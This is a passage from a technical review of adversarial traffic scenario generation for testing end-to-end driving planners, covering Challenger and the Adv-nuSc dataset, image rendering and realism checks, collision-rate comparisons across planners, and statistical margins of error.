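Scoring matters most, because without it UniAD collides about as rarely as in ordinary traffic. Its collision rate there is 0.64% within three seconds, on images from the same generator. Realistic driving by one nearby vehicle, without an adversarial aim, evidently isn't enough to make the planner collide more often.

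Refinement without scoring does worse than using neither, but the difference is too small to interpret. Twenty scenes contain about 800 samples, so 0.13% is roughly one colliding sample and 0.80% is about six. Samples from the same scene also tend to fail together, so the five-sample difference could come from a single scene.

Refinement has a larger effect, with roughly 49 colliding samples compared with 28 without it, but the test doesn't show why. If the version without refinement used the same batch size, it examined only a fifth as many paths, so some of the improvement may come from the additional attempts. A single batch five times as large would have been a useful comparison. The way Xu and colleagues count failures also complicates the result, because a version that produces more invalid scenes gets a lower number even if its valid scenes are just as difficult.

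The 2026 version also compares UniAD's collision rate on Adv-nuSc with its distance from the adversarial vehicle. Xu and colleagues regard the correlation as support for rewarding close encounters. Part of the correlation is probably geometric, though, because a planned path that is off by a metre can overlap a car half a metre away but not one five metres away, whether or not the planner misjudged what the other driver was doing.

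### Computing time

Generating one typical scene, with about 240 frames from six cameras, took 819 seconds on a server with four Nvidia L20 graphics processors.

| Step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling paths from the diffusion model | 17 | 2.1% |
| Simulating the controller and the vehicle | 211 | 25.8% |
| Scoring | 195 | 23.8% |
| Generating images | 395 | 48.3% |

Simulation and scoring ran mainly on CPUs, and Xu and colleagues expect that they could make both much faster. Image generation used all four GPUs.

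With batches of 128 paths, as Yang and colleagues used, five rounds would give Challenger 640 candidates at every planning step. Generating images for every candidate would take about 70 hours per scene instead of less than seven minutes.

The time per scene leaves out the runs that the filters and the ranking discarded, which also needed about seven minutes of searching each. If Xu and colleagues made all 1,500 possible runs, the search took up to 176 hours on one such server, compared with 17 hours for generating the images of the final 156 scenes.

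Challenger took 395 seconds on four GPUs, or about 0.44 GPU-hours, for 20 seconds of video. Seyam and colleagues needed more than three times as much GPU time for each of their clips, which were much shorter. Both groups used the same family of image generators, so the difference may be due to image size, settings or hardware.

### Several adversarial vehicles

To add a second adversarial vehicle, Challenger runs again on the altered scene before generating any images. It selects another vehicle and treats the first as ordinary traffic with a fixed path, so the new vehicle has to avoid the first and the two do not coordinate. It can add more vehicles the same way. By the figures above, each one adds about seven minutes of searching, while image generation takes the same time.

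Xu and colleagues show a scene in which two vehicles sandwich the ego vehicle and another in which two overtake it. These scenes are still solvable under Challenger's definition, but each additional vehicle can block other safe paths. Other vehicles may occupy the space a planner would normally use to slow down or move over slightly, even though the human driver's path is still clear.

### The 2026 version and the released files

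Xu and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. The planners' collision rates, the test on 20 recordings and the computing times are unchanged. They moved the procedure for several adversarial vehicles into the main text and left out the appendix with the score formulas and weights, so rebuilding the method still requires the 2025 version. They also warn that the tests do not replace real-world testing and that the videos are not meant for training systems that will be deployed.

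The released material includes the dataset, the code for the path search and the image generation, and the trained trajectory model. Users can choose the adversarial vehicle, the temperature, the number of rounds and the random seed. The published instructions have no separate step for the filters or the ranking between the path search and image generation, so scenes in a new dataset built from them may not have passed the same selection as those in Adv-nuSc. Seyam and colleagues ran Challenger's generation process on 50 nuScenes training scenes to compare it with their own method.

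Adv-nuSc uses the nuScenes file format, but existing planners need small changes before they can run on it. For UniAD, Xu and colleagues tell users to switch off a filter that only accepts the original scene names, and to sort the frames by scene and then by time. Two scenes made from the same recording can have the same timestamps, so sorting by time alone could mix their frames. If a planner that uses earlier frames ran on this mixed sequence, the adversarial vehicle would appear to jump back and forth between two paths.

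## Rendering the scenes and checking their realism

Challenger's search produces a traffic layout, which marks the road area and gives a box for every road user at every moment. An end-to-end planner needs six camera images of that layout. Software can either generate new video from the boxes and the map, or reconstruct the recorded street in 3D and move vehicles within it. With either method, a planner may fail because of flawed images rather than the adversarial vehicle's aggressive driving. Testers therefore have to check both the images and the vehicle's motion before they interpret a collision rate.

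### Generating video from boxes and a map

Xu and colleagues rendered the scenes with MagicDriveDiT, a diffusion model now called MagicDrive-V2, which turns noise into video guided by a description of the scene. *MagicDrive-V2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each frame by the 3D box and class of every object, a road map seen from above, the camera positions and the ego vehicle's movement. A text description adds the weather, the time of day and the surroundings. The model was trained on the 700 nuScenes training scenes and can generate 241 frames, enough for a full 20-second scene.

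Because this description doesn't include the original camera images, the model generates its own house fronts, trees and car colours. Even an unchanged scene therefore looks like a different street with the same layout.

In a recording, people add the boxes after the cameras have captured the scene. In this method the boxes come first, and the evaluator later uses them to check for collisions. If the model draws a car half a metre too far to the left, or omits it, the evaluator still uses the original box. A planner could then avoid the car in the image and be counted as colliding.

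Gao and colleagues measured how well the video matches the boxes by running an object detector on it. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score with a maximum of 100, was 18.2, a clear improvement on the 11.9 for the previous version of the generator. They don't give the detector's score on the real images, so it is hard to say how much detection accuracy is still lost in the generated video. They also scored only the first 16 frames of each video, little more than a second.

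Abrupt driving is probably harder to render than ordinary traffic because the model compresses every four frames into one block to save computation. With a simple method of feeding in the boxes, moving cars left trails behind them. Gao and colleagues largely solved this by compressing the boxes in step with the video, but four frames still cover a third of a second, in which a swerving car can move a metre or more relative to the ego vehicle.

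### SafeMVDrive and the problem of drawing crashes

*SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also generates video, but starts from a real moment in a nuScenes recording. A vision-language model receives the six camera images, with numbered boxes around all vehicles within 25 m, and selects a vehicle that could plausibly hit the ego vehicle. In simulation, 75% of the vehicles it selected could hit the ego vehicle, compared with 53% when the software chose the closest vehicle.

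A diffusion model then plans the paths in two stages. It first steers the selected vehicle into the ego vehicle. Then it keeps every other vehicle on its path from the first stage and looks for an ego path that avoids the crash. The finished scene therefore has a known safe path, although no human drove it. In many test samples, the planner starts in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre, which makes them harder than samples that start from calm driving.

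Zhou and colleagues generated the images with UniMLVG, which takes the real camera images of the first moment, along with boxes and maps. It generates 19 frames at a time, continuing from the last frame until the video is nine seconds long. They started from 250 randomly chosen moments and obtained 41 scenes.

The second stage exists because video generators draw crashes badly, as they have hardly any multi-camera crash footage to learn from. Zhou and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of videos and asked which looked more realistic. The study used the same generator for all the videos, so the comparison isolates the effect of the traffic. A score of 0.5 means people preferred a video half the time. Videos with the original traffic scored 0.60, the evasive scenes 0.57 and the same method's crash scenes 0.33. These results support Xu and colleagues' decision to exclude collisions from Adv-nuSc,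 though the study used only ten starting scenes.

### Reconstructing the street and moving vehicles within it

The alternative is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs in 3D space. The software adjusts the blobs until their projection into each camera matches the recorded images. If it keeps each vehicle's blobs separate from the background's, a tester can move a vehicle and re-render the scene.

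Most of the image then still shows the real street. The moved vehicle's place in each image is also calculated geometrically from its 3D position, so labels and images should agree better than in generated video. The main weakness is that the reconstruction can't show what the cameras never recorded. For example, if they recorded only the left side of a parked van, the right side will be missing when the van turns. A moved car also keeps the light and shade of its old position.

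To guard against this in CriticalScenes, Theocharous and colleagues record which of eight directions the cameras captured each vehicle from, and discard vehicles whose new path would expose a poorly covered side. A diffusion model called Fixer then repairs holes and smears in the rendered images. Finally, they run a detector to check that the moved vehicle is recognizable, and inspect the scenes by eye to remove any remaining bad ones.

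Theocharous and colleagues rejected 27% of their 259 candidate scenes despite these precautions, though their quality checks reject unsuitable geometry as well as bad images. They had chosen the 259 from the drivable threats for variety, so most of the drop from 1,060 attempts to 188 scenes was deliberate.

Xie and colleagues avoid the missing side of the car in RiskStage by inserting a new car. They choose whichever of ten ready-made 3D vehicle models best matches the colour of a vehicle in the recording. A diffusion model then adjusts the inserted car's lighting to the scene. To save time, it processes only images in which the inserted car changes enough pixels, plus a few preceding frames. This reduced the average number of images processed per run from 233 to 71.

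Their reconstruction is also faster, because a trained network predicts the blobs directly from the images. It takes 22 seconds per scene, compared with about 20 minutes for two methods that fit each scene separately. The quality is good for the images the network received but much lower for views it had to predict. The signal-to-noise ratio falls from 34.1 to 23.1 decibels, so the squared pixel error is roughly twelve times as large. The methods that fit each scene do no better on such views. The lower quality matters more in closed-loop tests, where the planner can drive off the recorded path, than in open-loop tests, where the cameras stay on it.

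### Cost and coverage

Reconstruction takes less time per scene when a tester makes many scenes from one recording. In CriticalScenes, the initial reconstruction takes a median of 59 minutes, but each further scene takes less than three minutes for planning, rendering and repair. With 3.5 accepted scenes per recording, the average is about 19.5 minutes per scene.

Xie and colleagues compared RiskStage with the two video-based methods and ran the timings on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Coverage is the share of the 150 nuScenes validation recordings for which a method has at least one valid scene.

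| Method | Seconds per valid scene | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| RiskStage | 112 | 79% |
| Challenger | 1,247 | 55% |
| SafeMVDrive | 1,487 | 21% |

The difference in speed is large enough to be convincing, but some of it probably comes from RiskStage making fewer images. It renders scenes at two frames per second, while the other two methods generate video at about twelve.

The coverage figures are less comparable. For Challenger and SafeMVDrive, Xie and colleagues counted the recordings represented in the released data. But Xu and colleagues released only their highest-ranked Challenger scenes, and Zhou and colleagues started from a random sample of moments for SafeMVDrive, so neither figure shows how often the method fails.

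For Adv-nuSc, the 55% corresponds to about 83 recordings, so almost half of the validation recordings are missing. The dataset's 156 scenes average nearly two per recording, so many share a street and most of their traffic with another scene.

Challenger's interactions also appear less varied than RiskStage's. Xie and colleagues sorted the scenes by the adversarial vehicle's position or movement at its closest approach (ahead, behind, alongside, cutting in, crossing or oncoming) and calculated the entropy of each method's distribution across these types. Challenger's 1.44 bits are equivalent to fewer than three equally common types, and RiskStage's 2.32 bits to about five. A planner's average on Adv-nuSc therefore depends heavily on how the planner handles a few kinds of encounter.

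### Redrawing unchanged scenes as a control

The most useful check on the images is to run the original traffic through the same generator. Xu and colleagues did this for all the validation scenes and called the result nuScenes-val-R. It keeps the recorded boxes, map and ego vehicle path, so only the images are new. If a planner does worse on nuScenes-val-R than on the original images, the drop is due to the generator, and any further drop on Adv-nuSc is probably due to the changed traffic. The planners' collision rates rose only slightly on nuScenes-val-R, so poor image quality in general cannot explain the much larger increase on Adv-nuSc.

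The size of the generator's own effect varies. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, ran the same kind of control with their generator, CompoSIA, and a planner called Epona. Redrawing alone raised the average open-loop collision rate from 0.35% to 0.59%. When they also changed the surrounding traffic, it reached 2.89%, which is about eight times the rate on real images and five times the rate on redrawn ones. The second comparison is the fairer measure of the traffic's effect.

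CompoSIA has separate inputs for the layout, the appearance of individual objects and the ego vehicle's movement. Zhan and colleagues argue that MagicDrive-V2 mixes these inputs, so that changing one disturbs the others. In their tests, MagicDrive-V2's camera followed a changed ego path much less accurately than the recorded one. This should have little effect on Adv-nuSc, because the ego vehicle keeps its recorded path there, but it would be a problem for closed-loop testing with such a generator.

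nuScenes-Atk, the 150-scene dataset from Sun Yat-sen University, also uses MagicDrive-V2. Its dataset card acknowledges minor rendering artefacts but gives no measurements of them. nuScenes-val-R could serve as a rough control for it, provided that both groups used similar generator settings.

Redrawing calm traffic does not show whether the generator draws adversarial vehicles accurately. An adversarial vehicle is often unusually close to the cameras and may appear at an angle that is rare in the training data, so the generator could distort it even if it draws ordinary traffic well. A stricter control would compare Adv-nuSc with redrawn scenes in which a car is equally close but drives normally.

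### Measuring image quality and consistency

Xu and colleagues scored the vehicles in their videos with two measures from VBench, a set of tests for generated video. Subject consistency is how well a vehicle keeps its appearance from frame to frame, and imaging quality is how clean the individual images are. They first located the vehicles with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, and discarded any marked area that didn't overlap a labelled vehicle.

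| Dataset | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes validation, real images | 0.835 | 0.380 |
| nuScenes-val-R | 0.817 | 0.347 |
| Adv-nuSc | 0.809 | 0.347 |

Redrawing the scenes causes most of the loss. The adversarial traffic lowers consistency by a further 0.008 and leaves imaging quality unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the more aggressive and complex driving, which is harder to draw.

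These averages are reassuring about the scenes as a whole but are a weak check on the adversarial vehicle, which is only one of many vehicles in a scene. Its appearance could deteriorate badly while the average barely changes. The measurement also includes only vehicles that the segmentation model found, so a vehicle that the generator failed to draw would not lower the score. Scoring the adversarial vehicle separately would solve the first problem, and counting boxes without a visible vehicle would solve the second.

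Other papers use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in generated and real images, and its video counterpart, FVD. Lower values are better for both. RiskStage has an FID of 6.8, compared with 25.9 for Challenger and 23.3 for SafeMVDrive, and its FVD is also far lower. But this comparison favours reconstruction because Xie and colleagues used real images of the same scenes as the reference. A reconstruction reuses what those images show, while a generator may produce a believable street that looks different.

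FID can also fail to reflect differences that people notice. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people found the crash videos far less realistic than the evasive ones, but the FID scores were close, at 22.2 and 20.6. FID treats each image separately, so a car that deforms over several frames may hardly affect the score.

### Checking that planners still detect the moved vehicle

A planner can misread an image that looks fine to a person, so it makes sense to test detection directly. Theocharous and colleagues checked how often UniAD and SparseDrive detected an object within 2 m of the moved vehicle's true centre, excluding moments when something blocked the view.

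| Distance to the moved vehicle | Detected by UniAD | Detected by SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 m | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 15 to 25 m | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| 25 to 35 m | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| All distances combined | 95.4% | 96.3% |

The combined figures look excellent mainly because the vehicle was usually close. UniAD's numbers imply that fewer than one in ten observations came from the 25–35 m range, but that range matters a lot for avoiding collisions. If an oncoming car and the ego vehicle approach each other at a combined 15 m/s, first detecting the car at 15 m instead of 30 m leaves the planner one second before impact instead of two.

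The figures come from 20 scenes that had already passed quality control, which included a detection test on the moved vehicle. Including rejected scenes would presumably have lowered the figures. It is also unclear how much of the decline with distance is due to rendering, since real cars are also harder to detect from far away. Theocharous and colleagues give one comparison, with NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that uses a different reconstruction method. In that test, UniAD detected 91.5% of target vehicles at 5–35 m and SparseDrive detected 93.5%. Because the scenes differ, the comparison shows only that the moved vehicles are about as detectable as those in an established test.

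Xu and colleagues report no such figures for Adv-nuSc, where they would be especially useful for explaining collisions. If a planner detects the adversarial vehicle and still hits it, the failure lies in forecasting or planning, but if it doesn't detect the vehicle, the generator may be the cause. A tester could separate the generator's effect from ordinary detection errors by running the same check on nuScenes-val-R and the original images, matching vehicles by distance.

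### Checking that a real car could drive that way

Good images can still show impossible driving. In Challenger, 41.9% of adversarial vehicles exceeded the hard-braking reference of 9.43 m/s², compared with 3.3% in RiskStage and 2.4% in SafeMVDrive. Xie and colleagues took the reference from a tyre test by ADAC, a German motoring association.

They estimated acceleration from positions half a second apart and counted only moving vehicles. To exceed the limit, a vehicle's velocity has to change by about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) from one half-second interval to the next. For a car at constant speed, an error in a single position would have to be about 1.2 m to produce this change. Small inaccuracies therefore seem unlikely to explain most of Challenger's 41.9%, especially since SafeMVDrive's share is so low when measured the same way. Half-second steps can also miss short peaks, so the true share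 could be higher.

Xie and colleagues don't say whether they measured the released Adv-nuSc scenes or new ones made with Challenger's code. They more likely measured the released scenes, because they used released data for the coverage figure, and their later planner tests on Challenger's scenes covered 83 original recordings, which matches that figure. But their timings suggest that they also ran the code themselves, so they may have measured new scenes.

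The path generator is probably not the main cause, because RiskStage also uses Challenger's pretrained diffusion model. RiskStage rejects adversarial paths that break its motion limits, so its low share is partly a result of this filter. Challenger could use a similar filter without changing how it generates paths or images.

A manoeuvre can pass this check and still be unrealistic. The reference value comes from braking, and few cars can speed up at even half that rate, yet a car speeding up at 8 m/s² would pass. A stricter test would use separate limits for braking, speeding up and cornering.

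If the 41.9% applies to Adv-nuSc as a whole, about 65 of its 156 scenes contain a manoeuvre beyond the tyre limit. Testers can identify these scenes by calculating peak accelerations from the released boxes, then report collision rates separately for the roughly 90 others. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues give that breakdown, so it is unknown how much of the increase in collisions depends on impossible manoeuvres.

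## Running planners on Adv-nuScenes and reading the scores

Xu and colleagues ran the official trained versions of UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive with default settings on the original nuScenes validation scenes, the redrawn control set nuScenes-val-R, and Adv-nuSc. They did not retrain any planner on generated images or adversarial traffic.

Later papers added three more planners. *FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a planner that concentrates on the few surrounding agents most relevant to the ego vehicle. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia et al., 2026) tested one that learns how its interactions with nearby agents will develop, and also listed a result for DIVER, which combines a diffusion model with reinforcement learning. The rates below are all average open-loop collision rates.

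| Planner | nuScenes | nuScenes-val-R | Adv-nuSc |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% |
| FocalAD | 0.09% | Not reported | 0.97% |
| DIVER | 0.07% | Not reported | 0.752% |
| GraphWorld | 0.08% | Not reported | 0.742% |

Every planner collides far more often on Adv-nuSc than on ordinary scenes, but the average collision rate doesn't show that planners differ in how early they collide. On Adv-nuSc, VAD's collision rate within the first second is 4.46%, compared with 0.80% for UniAD and less than 0.1% for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. A collision within the first second is more worrying than one at three seconds because a real car would have less time to replan.

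### Each planner probably had its own scoring code

Xu and colleagues probably scored each planner with its own evaluation code, so it is doubtful that their setup is the fair and direct comparison they describe. They don't name the code they used, but their published instructions for testing UniAD on Adv-nuSc run UniAD's own evaluation script.

The rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes fit this explanation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses SparseDrive's scoring method and lists UniAD at 0.610%, about twice the 0.29% in the table above. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) uses the stricter overlap test of Li and colleagues and lists UniAD's planner at 0.53%. SparseDrive's 0.107%, by contrast, is close to the 0.111% that Liao, Cheng and colleagues got for it with SparseDrive's method.

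The codes also seem to differ in how they average over time. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a widely used script from ST-P3, an older planner, that averages the L2 error over all waypoints up to 1, 2 or 3 seconds. SparseDrive's code appears to average collisions the same way, because its one-second collision rate on Adv-nuSc is 0.029%, or about 1.8 of the 6,115 samples, and counting each colliding sample once would give a whole number.

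The figure does make sense as an average over waypoints. The last six samples of each scene have less than three seconds of recorded future left, and leaving them out gives 5,179 samples. Each has two waypoints in the first second, or 10,358 in total, and three overlaps among those are 0.029%. All twelve SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive rates on nuScenes and Adv-nuSc match a whole number of overlaps on this basis, to the third decimal. (The six nuScenes-val-R rates match too if about 5,000 samples were usable there, instead of 5,119.)

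Xu and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of samples whose planned path hits something. But SparseDrive's three-second rate of 2.43% is probably the share of all waypoints up to three seconds that overlap something, which is lower because it includes the safer early waypoints.

| Waypoints on Adv-nuSc (inferred from the published rates) | SparseDrive overlaps | DiffusionDrive overlaps |
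|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 s | 3 | 7 |
| 1.5 and 2 s | 125 | 262 |
| 2.5 and 3 s | 627 | 864 |

SparseDrive's 627 overlaps in the third second are 6.1% of the waypoints in that second. They come from at least 314 different paths, so at least 6% of its paths collide. DiffusionDrive's rate in the third second is 8.3%. UniAD's code appears to report the value only at the given moment, which would help explain why its average L2 error is 1.03 m in the FocalAD paper but 0.73 m in the paper by Liao, Cheng and colleagues. If so, UniAD's 6.96% at three seconds should be compared with SparseDrive's 6.1%, not its 2.43%. Most of SparseDrive's apparent advantage over UniAD would then disappear, and DiffusionDrive might even do worse than UniAD.

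The overlap test may add to the problem. If Xu and colleagues scored UniAD and VAD with the older half-metre grid, false collisions would have inflated both planners' collision rates, probably more on Adv-nuSc's close passes than on ordinary scenes.

Both later papers use SparseDrive's scoring method, so their results are more comparable with the SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive rows than with the UniAD and VAD rows. Their tables repeat Xu and colleagues' UniAD and VAD rates unchanged, so they probably mix scoring methods too.

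### A collision with any object counts

The collision rate counts collisions with any labelled object, but only one of the roughly 82 objects in an average Adv-nuSc scene is the adversarial vehicle. A planner can fail by hitting a parked car that it would also have hit in the original traffic. Subtracting the planner's nuScenes-val-R collision rate roughly corrects for this. The correction is small for UniAD, at 0.32 percentage points out of 3.95%.

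The subtraction doesn't identify what the planner hit in the remaining cases. Xu and colleagues describe UniAD hitting a vehicle on its right while another overtook it on the left. The adversarial vehicle may well have caused that collision without being part of it. Testers could separate collisions with the adversarial vehicle from collisions with other objects by recording which object each path overlaps.

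The definition of a collision can also change the counts greatly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists 445 collision samples for SparseDrive, 463 for VAD and about 376 for UniAD on the ordinary nuScenes validation scenes. The first two counts would each be over 7% of the 6,019 samples, so the paper evidently counts collisions much more broadly than Xu and colleagues did.

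### Do scenes that defeat one planner defeat others?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether failures carry over between planners. They generated a pool of scenes and kept those in which one planner, the surrogate, collided in at least one sample. They then ran the other three planners on these scenes and counted the scenes in which each one collided. They used the surrogate only to select scenes and did not tailor the adversarial vehicle's path to it.

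The percentages are consistent with a single pool of scenes in which UniAD failed in 81, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. For example, 66 shared failures would be 81.5% of UniAD's 81 and 68.8% of VAD's 96, which match the two published figures. Xu and colleagues don't give these counts or the size of the pool. The last row of the table shows what each planner's overall failure rate would be if the pool was the 156 scenes of Adv-nuSc.

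| Scenes in which this planner failed | UniAD also fails | VAD also fails | SparseDrive also fails | DiffusionDrive also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (81) | – | 81.5% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| VAD (96) | 68.8% | – | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SparseDrive (94) | 44.7% | 59.6% | – | 85.1% |
| DiffusionDrive (100) | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | – |
| All scenes, assuming a pool of 156 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 64.1% |

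Xu and colleagues conclude that the planners may share vulnerabilities. The evidence is good for two pairs, UniAD with VAD and SparseDrive with DiffusionDrive. Shared vulnerabilities are unsurprising in the second pair because the nuScenes version of DiffusionDrive is SparseDrive with a different planning module. Shared scoring code could also contribute, since it would count the same false collisions against both planners.

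Whether failures transfer between the pairs more often than chance depends on the size of the pool, which had at least 140 scenes because VAD and DiffusionDrive together failed in that many different ones. If the pool had 156 scenes, UniAD was slightly less likely than average to fail in a scene where SparseDrive had failed, and none of the other transfers between the pairs was better than chance. If it had 300, the overall failure rates would be 27% to 33%, and every transfer rate in the table would be well above them. A high transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the victim's failure rate on the unfiltered pool.

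Even transfer above chance wouldn't prove that planners share a weakness, because some scenes are harder than others and many planners will fail in the hard ones for different reasons.

The counts are another reason to doubt the ranking by collision rate. UniAD failed in fewer scenes than SparseDrive, although its average collision rate on Adv-nuSc is almost four times as high. UniAD's failures could be concentrated in fewer scenes, but differences in how the rates were averaged would also produce this pattern.

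### The multiple depends on the baseline

UniAD's collision rate is 0.29% on nuScenes and 3.95% on Adv-nuSc, which is 13.6 times as high. Xu and colleagues report it as "12.6×" higher because they divide the increase by the original rate. They calculate the other three figures the same way. nuScenes-val-R is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the adversarial traffic because its images come from the same generator as Adv-nuSc's.

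| Planner | Published multiple | Adv-nuSc ÷ nuScenes | Adv-nuSc ÷ nuScenes-val-R | Increase over nuScenes-val-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 12.6 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 3.63 points |
| VAD | 26.1 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 6.68 points |
| SparseDrive | 8.6 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.87 points |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.9 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 1.51 points |

The order of the planners by multiple depends on the baseline. DiffusionDrive's multiple is larger than UniAD's when the baseline is the original images, but smaller when it is the redrawn images. Ranking the planners by the increase in percentage points gives the same order with either baseline.

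Ratios are also unstable because the baseline rates are low. If SparseDrive's rates are averages over waypoints, its three-second rate of 0.238% on nuScenes comes from only about 73 overlaps. If ten more of its paths on nuScenes had overlapped something at both 2.5 and 3 seconds, its ratio would have fallen from 9.6 to about 8.0 without any change in how it handles aggressive vehicles.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues claim that FocalAD has the smallest increase in collision rate of all the planners they compare, at 10.8×. This is the plain ratio of its 0.97% on Adv-nuSc to its 0.09% on nuScenes, so it isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' published multiples. The claim holds or fails depending on which SparseDrive result they use. In their table, their own rerun of the official SparseDrive model has a collision rate of 1.15% on Adv-nuSc and 0.10% on nuScenes, a ratio of 11.5. In their text,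 the Adv-nuSc rate is 1.03%, which gives a ratio of 10.3, smaller than FocalAD's. Rounding alone could also reverse the order, because FocalAD's 0.09% could be anything from 0.085% to 0.095%, which puts its ratio anywhere from 10.2 to 11.4.

UniAD's figures have a similar problem. Its nuScenes rate is 0.29% in the paper's table but 0.63% in the text. Using 0.63%, its ratio would be only 6.3, smaller than FocalAD's.

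The discrepancy in SparseDrive's collision rate affects FocalAD's claimed improvement as well as the multiple. FocalAD claims a 15.6% reduction in collisions relative to SparseDrive, using a rate of 1.15% for SparseDrive. With Xu and colleagues' rate of 1.026%, the reduction falls to about 5%. Both groups say they ran the official model, and their three-second rates almost agree (2.44% and 2.43%), but their two-second rates are 0.95% and 0.618%. Nobody has explained the difference between 1.15% and 1.026%, which is about two thirds as large as FocalAD's claimed improvement.

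A smaller multiple between a planner's collision rates on nuScenes and Adv-nuSc isn't a reliable sign that the planner is better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested FocalAD without its two new components and found collision rates of 0.16% on nuScenes and 1.17% on Adv-nuSc, a multiple of 7.3. The complete FocalAD has lower rates on both datasets but a larger multiple, because the components reduced its collision rate by a greater proportion on nuScenes than on Adv-nuSc.

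### How uncertain the rates are

A collision rate from 156 scenes is an estimate, and another set of scenes made the same way would give a somewhat different one. Treating the published rate $p$ as a share of $n$ independent samples, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For SparseDrive's three-second rate of 2.43% on 6,115 samples, the 95% margin of error is about 0.39 percentage points if the samples are independent. They aren't, because each scene supplies about 39 samples, half a second apart, and a planner that misjudges a cut-in in one sample will often misjudge it again in the next.

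To allow for this, one can multiply the margin by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of samples per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between collisions in the same scene. A value of 0 means the samples are independent, and 1 means that all samples in a scene have the same outcome. Nobody has published $\rho$ for Adv-nuSc, so the values here are assumptions.

| Assumed correlation | 95% margin for a rate of 2.43% | Equivalent number of independent samples |
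|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.39 points | 6,115 |
| 0.1 | ±0.85 points | about 1,270 |
| 0.2 | ±1.13 points | about 710 |

The transfer experiment gives a rough idea of the true correlation between samples within a scene. If UniAD's samples were independent and each had a 6.96% chance of a collision, about 147 of the 156 scenes would contain at least one. The inferred number is 81, assuming again that the pool was Adv-nuSc. In a beta-binomial model, which gives each scene its own collision probability, a correlation of 0.2 would produce about 79. So 0.2 seems more realistic than 0.1, though the estimate relies on several assumptions.

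Scenes made from the same recording are probably correlated as well. Grouping the samples by the roughly 83 original recordings instead of by scene raises the margin to about 1.1 points, even if the correlation is only 0.1.

SparseDrive's three-second rate rises from 0.24% on nuScenes to 2.43% on Adv-nuSc. This increase of 2.2 points is the main result, and it is well outside even the widest of these margins. Differences between the better planners are less certain. GraphWorld's three-second rate is 1.78%, 0.65 points below SparseDrive's. If the two results came from separate sets of scenes, the margin on that difference would be about 0.5 points with independent samples, but 1.1 points, which is larger than the difference itself, with a correlation of 0.1.

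The average rates of DIVER and GraphWorld differ by 0.010 percentage points, which is too little to rank the two planners. If the rates are shares of the 6,115 samples, the difference is 0.6 of a sample. If they are averages over waypoints, it is about six overlaps at three seconds, which a few paths could produce. Song and colleagues present GraphWorld's average as the lowest, though they give it as 0.738% in their text and 0.742% in their table. For comparison, Seyam and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, found rates of 0.088% and 0.079% on ordinary nuScenes scenes, and described the rate as unchanged.

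These margins don't account for randomness in training. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same data from different random starting values, will collide on different samples. Liao, Cheng and colleagues trained each of their SparseDrive variants ten times and reported the averages, a practice worth copying.

### Comparing planners on the same samples

The margins above are wider than they need to be for comparing two planners, because both planners face the same scenes. Many samples are easy for both or hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which planner is better. A paired comparison uses only the samples on which exactly one of them collides. If planner A alone collides on $b$ samples and planner B alone on $c$, the difference in their rates is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin, again assuming independent samples, is

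$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose planner A collides on 149 of the 6,115 samples and planner B on 109, which gives rates of 2.43% and 1.78%. If both collide on 100 of the same samples (an invented number), A alone collides on 49 and B alone on 9. The difference between the rates is 0.65 points, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of 0.51 points, about twice as large. Pairing would reduce the margin less if the planners had fewer failures in common.

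Resampling whole scenes accounts for correlation within scenes without assuming a value for $\rho$. The tester draws 156 scenes at random from the 156, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two planners. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. Resampling whole recordings instead would also account for correlation between scenes from the same recording.

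*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports paired differences and intervals from resampled scenes on ordinary nuScenes. The intervals can be very wide. For one type of failure, the interval for a 7.3-point difference between two methods of predicting collisions ran from −14.2 to 16.8 points.

A paired comparison requires knowing which samples collided, and a published average doesn't show that. Authors should release a small file with the six planned waypoints for every sample. Adv-nuSc's boxes are already public, so anyone could then score all the planners with the same code, see which object each path hit and resample the scenes. This would answer most of the open questions about the rates in this section without rerunning any planner.

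### Reporting checklist

A paper that reports results on Adv-nuSc should:

- name the scoring code and version, and run every planner in the table through it, including older ones
- say whether the three-second rate counts colliding paths, overlaps at three seconds or an average over waypoints, and how many samples it covers
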